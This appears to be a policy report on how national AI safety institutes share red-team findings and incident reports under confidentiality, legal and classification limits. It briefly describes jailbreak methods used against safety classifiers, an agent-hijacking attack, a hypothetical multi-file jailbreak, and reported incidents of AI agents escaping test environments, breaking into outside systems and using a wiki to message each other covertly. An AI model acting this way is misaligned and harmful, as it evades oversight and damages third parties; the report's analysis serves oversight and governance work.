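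Anthropic gave both institutes access to several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", programs that try to spot and block attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The testers got past early versions by disguising requests, hiding instructions and splitting harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some of these weaknesses. It also reports that one attack led the company to restructure the whole system of safeguards, because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks.

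Anthropic credited most of these discoveries to "government red-teamers" without naming the institute. It also didn't say how long the fixes took, though it mentioned daily contact with the testers during critical phases. The account doesn't show whether the UK institute found a given weakness and told the US institute, or whether both found it independently.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) states that US CAISI's research and evaluations "were completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". UK AISI praised its "successful collaboration" with US CAISI in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But OpenAI described two projects, one with each institute, and gave no example of either institute passing a finding to the other. Both accounts can be true, since the institutes could have run separate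 projects and still talked regularly.

### Who heard about the ChatGPT Agent flaws, and when

The flaws in ChatGPT Agent are the best example for tracing where a finding goes after the tester makes it, because OpenAI gave a rough date and said how long the repair took.

| Who learned of the flaws | When | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Probably July 2025 | Its testers found the flaws and built a working attack |
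| OpenAI | Immediately afterwards | US CAISI reported the attack, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day |
| UK AISI | Unknown | US CAISI described its work as a partnership with UK AISI, but neither institute mentioned passing on this finding |
| The public | 12 September 2025 | OpenAI described the flaws in general terms |
| The other eight members | Unknown, but by 12 September at the latest | No public record that anyone told them before OpenAI's post |

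UK AISI very likely knew before the public did. Its testers were attacking the same product in the same months, and a way to take over the agent would have been useful to them. But this is an inference from the circumstances, and the evidence is weaker than Anthropic's explicit June 2024 statement about sharing test results.

None of the other eight members appears anywhere on the path before OpenAI's post, which came up to ten weeks after the discovery.

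This delay probably did little harm. OpenAI runs ChatGPT Agent on its own servers, so a single fix protected users everywhere, even if their governments knew nothing about it. It also made sense to tell few people before the fix, because each additional person who knew of the flaw could have leaked it.

The argument for secrecy gets weaker once the developer has fixed its product. Attackers may also be able to combine ordinary software flaws with a hijacked agent in other companies' products. A Japanese or French institute that heard this in July could have begun checking agents popular in its own country. The argument is weaker still for open-weight models, since a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Warning other governments may then be one of the few useful steps left.

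### Does the practice continue in 2026?

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the US testing programme and that OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their agreements. In June, Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal's reporting, wrote that US CAISI would probably keep evaluating models internally but might not be able to publish its findings.

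Both institutes tested at least one of the same models that year: GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The renamed US center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), lists its assessment of GLM-5.2 in the news on its NIST page. UK AISI included the model in a study of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

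The institutes ran these tests in parallel and published them separately. They may have compared notes, and no access agreement would have prevented that because the model was open-weight. They may also have run joint tests that neither published. As late as 12 October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the US center, under its new name, as a partner in its three years of testing. Both governments that signed the memorandum had left office by then, so the working relationship has outlasted them.

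In early September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted model for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, without giving it to UK AISI first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had let UK AISI test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations. Ticong (2026) asked in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* why the new version was treated differently. One possible reason was the July tests described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, in which agents running mostly on Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations.

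Another explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

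The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies launched all three on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). UK AISI could presumably still test them as an ordinary customer. But it would have lost the chance to report weaknesses before launch, and perhaps also the special access, such as to versions without safeguards, that made its 2025 work so productive.

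The White House then reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the interruption lasted 17 days, and that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over models and depends on their goodwill.

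The White House's request was about models, not findings, so the US center could in principle have tested the models and told the UK institute what it found. No public record shows whether it did. The US government wanted time to secure its own systems, so it seems unlikely to have passed on the most sensitive results during that time.

### A pattern for the network, or a way around it?

The two governments said in their memorandum that they wanted similar collaborations with other countries, and in some respects they followed through. Singapore joined them for the network's pilot in late 2024, when technical experts from the three institutes met weekly, according to NIST. Several other national institutes now use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes. People who see the UK-US partnership as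 a working model for the network can cite all of this as evidence.

In these cases, the institutes shared their methods more widely than their full findings. Findings on unreleased models and developers' internal safeguards went to the developer, in some cases to the partner institute, and eventually to the public in a shortened form. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned the network in its account of the 2025 work. According to the AI Security Institute, the whole network discussed evaluation tools and open questions about testing agents when it met in Seoul in July 2026.

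The public evidence suggests, on balance, that the UK and US institutes share findings with each other without passing them on to the rest of the network. They may not be deliberately excluding the other eight members, since their channel is older than the network, the network's texts don't entitle the others to anything, and a contract may forbid the two institutes to tell them. They may also share some information privately with close allies such as Canada and Australia.

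The arrangement would be hard to copy because it relies on both institutes having access agreements with the same developers and enough specialists to attack the same products. A single agreement among all ten members would be more practical than 45 memoranda, one for each pair, but most members would still need their own access or permission to see what others had found. Singapore and South Korea managed a partial version in their follow-up test, but it left out unreleased models, which governments most want to know about early.

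The EU has dealt directly with the developer, Anthropic. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026). ENISA is not a member of the network, but the EU AI Office is. The office is part of the Commission, so it may learn what ENISA finds even if the UK and US institutes tell it nothing.

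## Which members receive incident reports that they could share?

The EU AI Office is the only member of the network known to have a legal right to incident reports from the companies that build the most capable models. In the United States, developers send such reports to state governments, and no known federal rule routes them to US CAISI. The other eight members rely on voluntary reports from companies, or belong to governments where another agency receives reports of technical failures. Most members therefore have few incident reports to share, regardless of what they have agreed to share.

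### The EU AI Office

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, these providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible fixes, to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

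Article 73 separately requires incident reports for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those reports go to national regulators. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) left out the Article 55 duty, noting that it is separate. The AI Office may therefore hear about a failure in a model but not about a failure in a product that another company built on that model.

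The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" is. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, does:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

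Press coverage gives no total for the reports received so far, but it describes three incidents at OpenAI. The company told the AI Office about the most serious one, in which its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the second incident. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed a filing about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets seem to rely on the same Commission briefing, so one of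 them may have misunderstood which incident the filing was about.

The third incident concerns RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' other claims. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had no formal report.

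By mid-October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. This comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

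In November the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It therefore probably did not have a full set of incident reports.

#### Does the duty cover unreleased models?

Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was an internal research model it had never released. In August, Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) take the opposite view of this case in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

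If Küsters is right, OpenAI told the AI Office about the hack voluntarily, and another developer in that position could choose not to report. Companies test their newest models internally for months, often with fewer safeguards than the public version will have, so this exemption could cover many of the incidents that other governments would most want to know about.

### The United States

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires the reporting form to cover whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a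 model.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. They submit these summaries and their incident reports through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where members of the public can also report incidents. California therefore explicitly requires information about models in internal use, while it is unclear whether the EU's duty covers them.

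But the law's threshold is high. An incident generally counts as critical if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. The California State Assembly summarised catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face hack may not have qualified, since it injured nobody.

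California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. The law doesn't mention foreign governments. A report could still reach the network if California sent it to the federal government, a federal official gave it to US CAISI, and US CAISI shared it with its partners, but nobody has to take any of these steps.

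Another provision could eventually bring reports to US CAISI directly. California may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least about as strict, even if no reports go to California. If US CAISI ran such a federal scheme and California approved it, developers could report to US CAISI instead of the state office.

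Outsiders can't yet tell how many reports California has received, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The office's first annual summary, with anonymised and combined figures, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

California's government seems to think it gets too little information about AI incidents. In November it recommended expanding incident reporting after dozens of recent incidents in which, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), models escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, also lists getting the government enough information on serious incidents among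 the state's remaining tasks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These reports will also go to the state.

There is no equivalent general federal duty. In a September 2026 Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella found that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing. Federal rules apply if the event also falls into an older category. For example, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, but that disclosure is for investors rather than US CAISI.

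Congress has considered a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes earlier bills that proposed establishing or exploring a voluntary reporting system at NIST, US CAISI's parent agency. For now, US CAISI's only known sources of information about model failures are its own tests and developers that choose to talk to it.

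### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan

Wei and Heim found that as of July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, so the nine governments in the network besides the EU had no such mandate. Changes since then are clearest for the United States.

UK AISI has no known legal right to developers' incident reports. The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025, essential services and some of their suppliers would report cyber incidents to regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

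UK AISI may still hear about incidents informally. OpenAI could easily have mentioned one at their weekly meetings in 2025, but a company can leave out whatever it likes in such conversations. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no commitment by OpenAI to notify governments of serious incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an internal framework meant to speed up its incident reporting.

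South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to set up risk management that can monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These submissions are closer to compliance files than to incident reports with a deadline. The Korean institute is part of a research institute that the ministry funds, so it could presumably see the files if the ministry wanted its help.

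Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, the government analyses cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights and interests. Businesses should cooperate, but the Act sets no fines and no deadline for reporting an incident. The government could ask Japan's institute to help with such an analysis, but companies have no duty to report to the institute.

### Canada, Australia, Singapore, France and Kenya

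Canada's position is the best documented of these five. Its voluntary code recommends that developers keep a database of incidents reported after release. Medical device makers, consumer product makers and transport companies must report safety incidents to their own regulators, whether or not AI was involved. The Government of Canada's 2026 consultation, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, asks how to define a serious AI incident, who should report it and who should collect the reports. It doesn't propose that the Canadian institute, or any other body, collect them.

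Australia's government decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws for AI. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI encourages developers to report incidents but is voluntary. French regulators can receive incident reports under the EU's AI Act, but the Act names no role for INESIA, the French member of the network. Kenya requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal data to its data protection commissioner. This requirement would cover some AI incidents, but the commissioner doesn't represent Kenya in the network.

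In the table, "none known" means that no duty or power is publicly established.

| Body | Source of incident reports | Legal basis | Known power to share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Act, Article 55 | With foreign regulators, under confidentiality arrangements |
| US CAISI | Developers, voluntarily; possibly California | None known; state laws send reports to state bodies | None known; California's law doesn't mention foreign governments |
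| UK AISI | Developers, voluntarily | None known | None known |
| South Korea's institute | Possibly its ministry, which receives developers' risk management results | AI Basic Act, for the ministry | None known |
| Japan's institute | Possibly the government's analyses of harmful cases | AI Promotion Act, for the government | None known |
| Canada's institute | None known; some regulators receive reports | Sector laws, for regulators | None known |
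| Australia's institute | None known | None known | None known |
| Singapore's institute | None known; a voluntary framework encourages reports | None known | None known |
| France's INESIA | None known; French regulators receive some reports | AI Act, for regulators | None known for INESIA |
| Kenya's representative | None known; the data commissioner receives breach reports | Data protection law, for the commissioner | None known |

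### Does this explain why the members pool so little?

The members with the deepest access to unreleased models, UK AISI and US CAISI, have no known right to incident reports, while the EU AI Office has that right but no comparable record of testing models before release. This could explain why the members seem to pool so little information, since no member sees both what a model can do before release and what goes wrong afterwards. The Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. UK AISI's testers could probably help the Commission with this because they have seen OpenAI's internal safety monitors at work.

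But this division should also give the members a reason to trade reports. Aviation shows that combining partial records can be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which most reports came through one central system but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already submitted. The division alone would therefore not explain a lack of pooling, because something would also have to stop the members from trading.

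Confidentiality terms are one likely obstacle to sharing, and another is that the AI Office can fine the companies that report to it. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn from accidents and hold companies responsible for them, because the threat of a penalty discourages voluntary reports. A developer that talks openly to UK AISI as a technical partner might say less if the AI Office could learn what it said. UK AISI cannot compel the developer to talk, so it could lose more information by sharing than it would gain from the AI Office.

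The explanation also depends on there being plenty of reports to pool. Public sources confirm one formal report to the AI Office, about the Hugging Face hack, and there may have been a second, about the wiki. OpenAI had also described the hack publicly, so the AI Office could have added only what that account left out. The seven members other than the EU, UK and US bodies appear to have neither special access to unreleased models nor a steady supply of reports, so the division between access and legal rights hardly applies to them.

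A shortage of reports therefore probably explains more than the division does. A legal right to receive reports doesn't help much if the developer misses the incident or considers it exempt. Outside researchers, not the AI Office, uncovered the wiki takeover. Even if all ten members had shared everything companies told them, they might have learned of the takeover no sooner than the public did.

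## What may a testing partner pass on to other governments?

An institute that finds a flaw in an unreleased model can tell the developer at once, but telling another government is harder. The institute may have promised the developer to keep its findings confidential, a law may forbid its staff to share them, or its government may have classified them. Even when nothing forbids sharing, the institute may hold back test questions it wants to reuse or details that would help an attacker.

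It matters which of these limits applies, because they differ in who, if anyone, can lift them. A developer can waive its own confidentiality in an email, but only a government can declassify a result. Publishing a working attack is dangerous even if the developer and the government both permit it.

### What is public about the access agreements

The UK and US institutes have announced access agreements with developers, but the announcements leave out the confidentiality terms, so outsiders have to infer them from press releases and what the parties did afterwards.

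In August 2024, the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI covering access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its UK counterpart on feedback to the companies, which would require the two institutes to discuss at least some of their findings. Presumably the agreements allowed this, or the developers consented separately. The announcement mentions no other foreign partner.

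UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists sharing model access among the aims of the two institutes' April 2024 agreement. A partner that can use the model needs to be told much less, because it can check a finding itself. But an institute has only the access that a developer grants it, so it probably could not share that access with another government without the developer's agreement.

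By May 2026 the US center had renegotiated its agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement gives some idea of how sensitive the results are:

- Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from across the US government may take part, and they give feedback through a task force of national security specialists from several agencies.
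- The agreements support testing in classified environments.
- US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

NIST also wrote that the agreements "support information-sharing", but did not say with whom. It named the UK institute in 2024 but no foreign partner in 2026. The new terms may be narrower, though a press release is poor evidence of what the agreements allow.

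Microsoft announced its agreements with the US and UK institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It plans to work on adversarial testing with the US center, and on high-risk capabilities and safeguards with UK AISI. It also wants to work with other institutes through the network on testing priorities and methods. Microsoft didn't say whether the US and UK institutes may share what they find in its models with each other or anyone else.

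When US CAISI announced that it had helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix security flaws in 2025, it referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. This is further but weak evidence that its agreements give developers control over publication, since CAISI may have done it out of courtesy.

### The laws that bind an institute's staff

US officials must protect a developer's secrets even without a contract. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets learned on the job "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. The Act has no general exception for friendly governments, so a US CAISI engineer would need legal authority to describe a developer's unpublished safeguards to a Japanese counterpart. The developer's written consent would normally be enough.

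A second US rule covers cooperative research and development agreements, the standard contracts under which federal laboratories work with companies. A laboratory may not disclose confidential commercial information that it obtained from the company. If results that the laboratory itself produces during the work would have been confidential had the company supplied them, the laboratory may choose to protect them for up to five years. A description of a developer's safety monitor would fall under the ban, but an institute might be able to choose whether to protect its own measurement of how often the monitor fails.

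It isn't clear that this second rule applies to tests of new models. NIST called the 2024 deals memoranda of understanding and the 2026 ones simply agreements. NIST's *Announcement* records that it did use the research contract with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for secure computing between organisations.

#### The EU's condition for foreign authorities

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the EU AI Office, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code, public and national security, and the integrity of investigations. Article 55 places developers' incident reports under the same confidentiality duty.

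Article 78 also has a way out. The Commission and EU countries may exchange confidential information with the regulatory authorities of countries outside the EU if three conditions hold:

1. The exchange is necessary.
2. It follows the relevant international and trade agreements.
3. The two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

The arrangement can cover two parties or many, so the eight members outside the EU could in principle sign one together. The phrase "regulatory authorities" is a harder problem, because UK AISI and US CAISI test models and give advice but don't regulate anyone. Read strictly, Article 78 could allow the AI Office to send a confidential incident report to a foreign regulator but not to its own partners in the network. On a more generous reading, an institute could count as part of a government that regulates. The network's public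 texts don't address the question.

The article also preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. This should help an authority send an urgent warning, but it creates no new right to send one to Singapore or Kenya. France's INESIA is inside the EU, so the condition for foreign authorities doesn't apply to it.

#### UK information law

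In Britain, the common law of confidence protects what a developer tells UK AISI in private. A court can award damages for a breach, but it can also excuse a disclosure that serves the public interest. A warning about a serious danger would have a reasonable chance of qualifying, especially if the institute told only people who could act on it.

The Freedom of Information Act also gives anyone the right to request information that a public body holds. The Act exempts information the body received in confidence from someone else, but UK AISI's own test results don't fit that exemption neatly because the institute produced them itself. It would more likely rely on the exemption for commercial interests, under which officials must weigh secrecy against the public interest.

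A further exemption covers confidential information from another state. This should reassure foreign institutes, which will want to know whether a journalist could obtain a report they send to the UK. The same question arises in every country that receives the report, so a member sharing with all the others would have to consider nine sets of rules. It would also have to consider data protection law if the logs contain users' personal details.

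### Results that a government has classified

Some tests require secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these need "very sensitive knowledge". To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the tester has to know which steps are difficult, and the test questions may reveal them. The result can therefore be secret even if the developer is willing to publish it.

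Governments normally share classified information under security agreements, and the recipient may not pass it to a third country without the sender's permission. The US, UK, Canada and Australia have well-used channels through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which also includes New Zealand. Japan, South Korea and France have agreements with the US that protect classified military information. Such channels suit pairs of countries or small groups of allies better than a network of ten, and the people using them may work for intelligence agencies rather than AI safety institutes.

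A US executive order of June 2026 probably increased the amount of classified material. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days, on terms that include confidentiality. If the test is classified, its results may be too. US officials might then be unable to tell a partner whether a model had crossed the threshold, even if the developer agreed.

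The order also lets developers in the scheme work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who see a model early. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order has no criteria for this choice, so a foreign institute can't tell from the order whether it could qualify. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the unpublished testing framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

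Governments can also restrict access to the model itself. In June 2026 the US temporarily imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Under such restrictions, a partner can read a finding it receives but can't try to reproduce it.

### Attack details and test questions

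Contracts and secrecy laws restrict an institute from outside. An institute with neither would still have reasons of its own to withhold some things.

The first is hazard, because a full account of an attack is also a set of instructions for it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) warns that the same is true, to a lesser degree, of the methods testers use to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. It adds that leaked results could point attackers towards lines of research they would otherwise have thought unpromising. Even a score alone can guide attackers, because it shows which model is worth stealing.

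Before a model is released, people outside the company can use an attack on it only if they steal the model. Once the model is on sale, anyone can use the attack until the developer fixes the flaw. The most dangerous period may therefore begin on launch day, when the developer also has the least commercial reason to object to disclosure.

The other reason is the integrity of the test. If the questions leak, developers may train later models on them, on purpose or by accident, and a high score then shows only that the model has seen the answers. Questions can also leak to the company being tested, because they pass through its computers when an evaluator uses its model over the internet. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a semi-private set and held back their fully private one, according to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*.

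Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of overlapping sets. A privacy problem arises when information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator overlaps with what the evaluator needs. Another arises when information the evaluator wants to hide overlaps with what the owner needs. When both overlaps exist, the problem is mutual. For example, an evaluator may want a version of the model without safeguards while the owner wants to see the test questions, and neither wants to share.

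A foreign institute adds a third party to this arrangement. It needs the attack, which the developer wants to keep secret, and perhaps the evaluator's questions, which the evaluator wants to keep secret. If the evaluator trusts the institute, it can share the questions on its own, but it needs the developer's agreement to share the attack.

### Canada's advice on selective disclosure

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute listed the network's open questions, including what information evaluators should share. In July ISED, the Canadian federal innovation department that houses the country's institute, offered an answer in a post titled *What information should AI evaluators share?* The post is part of a series on good practice to which the EU AI Office, INESIA and the Singapore institute also contributed.

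The Canadians start from openness and write that "the default posture should be to maximize transparency". They want every evaluator to disclose at least five things:

- what the test is for, and what kind of use it represents
- what the evaluator measured and how
- which model or system it tested, with the version and settings
- how uncertain the results are, and where they may not apply
- any conflict of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer

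The item on uncertainty includes the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

The Canadians then list what evaluators may need to withhold. Data sets with dangerous content, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks, should go only to vetted recipients who need them. Everyone else should get a description of how the evaluator built and checked the data, perhaps with invented examples. Evaluators should keep a large part of their test questions private so that developers can't train on them. They should also not publish any details of a jailbreak test that would help someone repeat the attack.

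How much to disclose depends on who is asking. The post describes three audiences:

- The *public* should get enough to understand the results, with as little risk of misuse as possible.
- *Trusted actors*, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive information under suitable controls.
- *Developers* and owners of systems may need the detailed findings, including the vulnerabilities, so that they can fix them.

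ISED says that results documenting how a jailbreak works "could be securely transmitted" to trustworthy parties with an established role in making models safer, such as the developer and government institutions like the network's members. This is more specific than the founding texts, which provided only for sharing results "as appropriate". One member thus named the other nine as suitable recipients of some of the most dangerous material that a tester produces.

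Still, the post is advice to evaluators of every kind, including companies and independent researchers, and not an agreement between the members. Its wording is "could", so an institute that shares no jailbreaks hasn't gone against it. The Canadians set up no channel and name nobody to contact. The passage also concerns test results, and the post has no equivalent advice on incidents.

A bigger gap is that the Canadians give hazard and test integrity as reasons for withholding information, but don't discuss trade secrets, access agreements or the law, which could also stop an institute from following their advice. For example, an institute that sent a jailbreak of an unreleased model to all the other members would be acting in the spirit of the post but might well be breaking its contract. The Canadians may have thought the contracts were too obvious to mention, or too different from one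 evaluator to the next.

### One finding and four audiences

A hypothetical case shows how the limits combine. An institute tests a model three weeks before its planned release. It finds that the model refuses a dangerous request in a single message but often complies when the tester spreads the request over several files. The attack works in 62 of 100 attempts, so the true rate is probably between 52% and 71%.

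In this example, the access agreement lets the institute discuss its results with one named partner, but the institute needs the developer's consent to tell anyone else. No government has classified anything. The table shows what the institute may pass on and, in brackets, the limit that determines each answer.

| | Developer | One named partner | All ten members | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method, in general terms | Yes, without the reusable questions (test integrity) | Yes, with the questions if it trusts the partner (test integrity) | Yes, unless the method reveals the developer's safeguards (access agreement) | In outline only (hazard and test integrity) |
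| Score | Yes | Yes (access agreement) | Only with consent (access agreement) | Only with consent (access agreement) |
| Model's name | Already known | Yes (access agreement) | Only with consent (access agreement and trade-secret law) | Only with consent before launch (access agreement and trade-secret law) |
| Working attack | Yes, at once | Yes, over a secure channel (access agreement, then hazard) | Only with consent, and then to those who can use it (access agreement, then hazard) | No (hazard) |

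The developer's permission makes the most difference in the column for all ten members. With it, the other institutes could have the score and the name immediately, and those able to protect and use the attack could have that too. The public could have the score and the name with the developer's permission, but not the attack. More generous access agreements would therefore help other governments more than ordinary readers.

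Leaving out the model's name works badly when the institute shares the score. A partner told only that "a model" failed 62% of the time can't use that to protect anyone. There are also so few leading developers that the date of the test may reveal the name.

The attack is more useful to share without naming the developer, because a partner can try it on models already on sale in its own country. The institute invented the attack, so it can fairly argue that the attack isn't the developer's secret. That argument fails if the institute found the weakness only because the developer had explained its safeguards in confidence. For example, OpenAI let UK testers see its safety monitors' reasoning in 2025, and it would have been hard afterwards to separate what the testers discovered from what OpenAI had shown them.

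The table would change under different assumptions. If the attack drew out classified knowledge about weapons, even the developer's engineers might need security clearances to read the full report, and the partner would receive it through a government channel or not at all. If the EU AI Office held the information and had received it in a developer's compulsory report, Article 78, rather than a contract, would determine what the office could pass on.

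A testing partner's duty of confidence may continue after a model goes on sale, even though the model's name is then public and any institute can test it as a customer. An agreement could end the duty on release day, but the duty would still cover a model that is never released.

An incident also produces evidence that an access agreement may not cover. Suppose the model broke into a hospital's server during a test. The hospital has its own logs and never signed anything with the developer, so it could give the logs to its government, which could pass them on if the hospital agreed. Facts about an incident may therefore sometimes be easier to share than a test result, at least when the incident has a victim outside the developer.

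### Should institutes keep developers' secrets so strictly?

The argument for strict confidentiality is that companies give access voluntarily. Thurnherr argues that if the UK or US institute handles proprietary information carelessly or shares it too widely, companies may withhold information in future. The institute might not know what to ask for. It would then have less to share, so a rule that favours partners could eventually leave them worse off.

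The risk of leaks is another reason to limit how many institutes receive a report. If each institute that holds a report had a 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 2% with two holders and nearly 10% with ten. The benefit of sharing doesn't grow as steadily. The second institute may have specialists who can reproduce the attack and find others like it, while the tenth may have no staff available to read the report.

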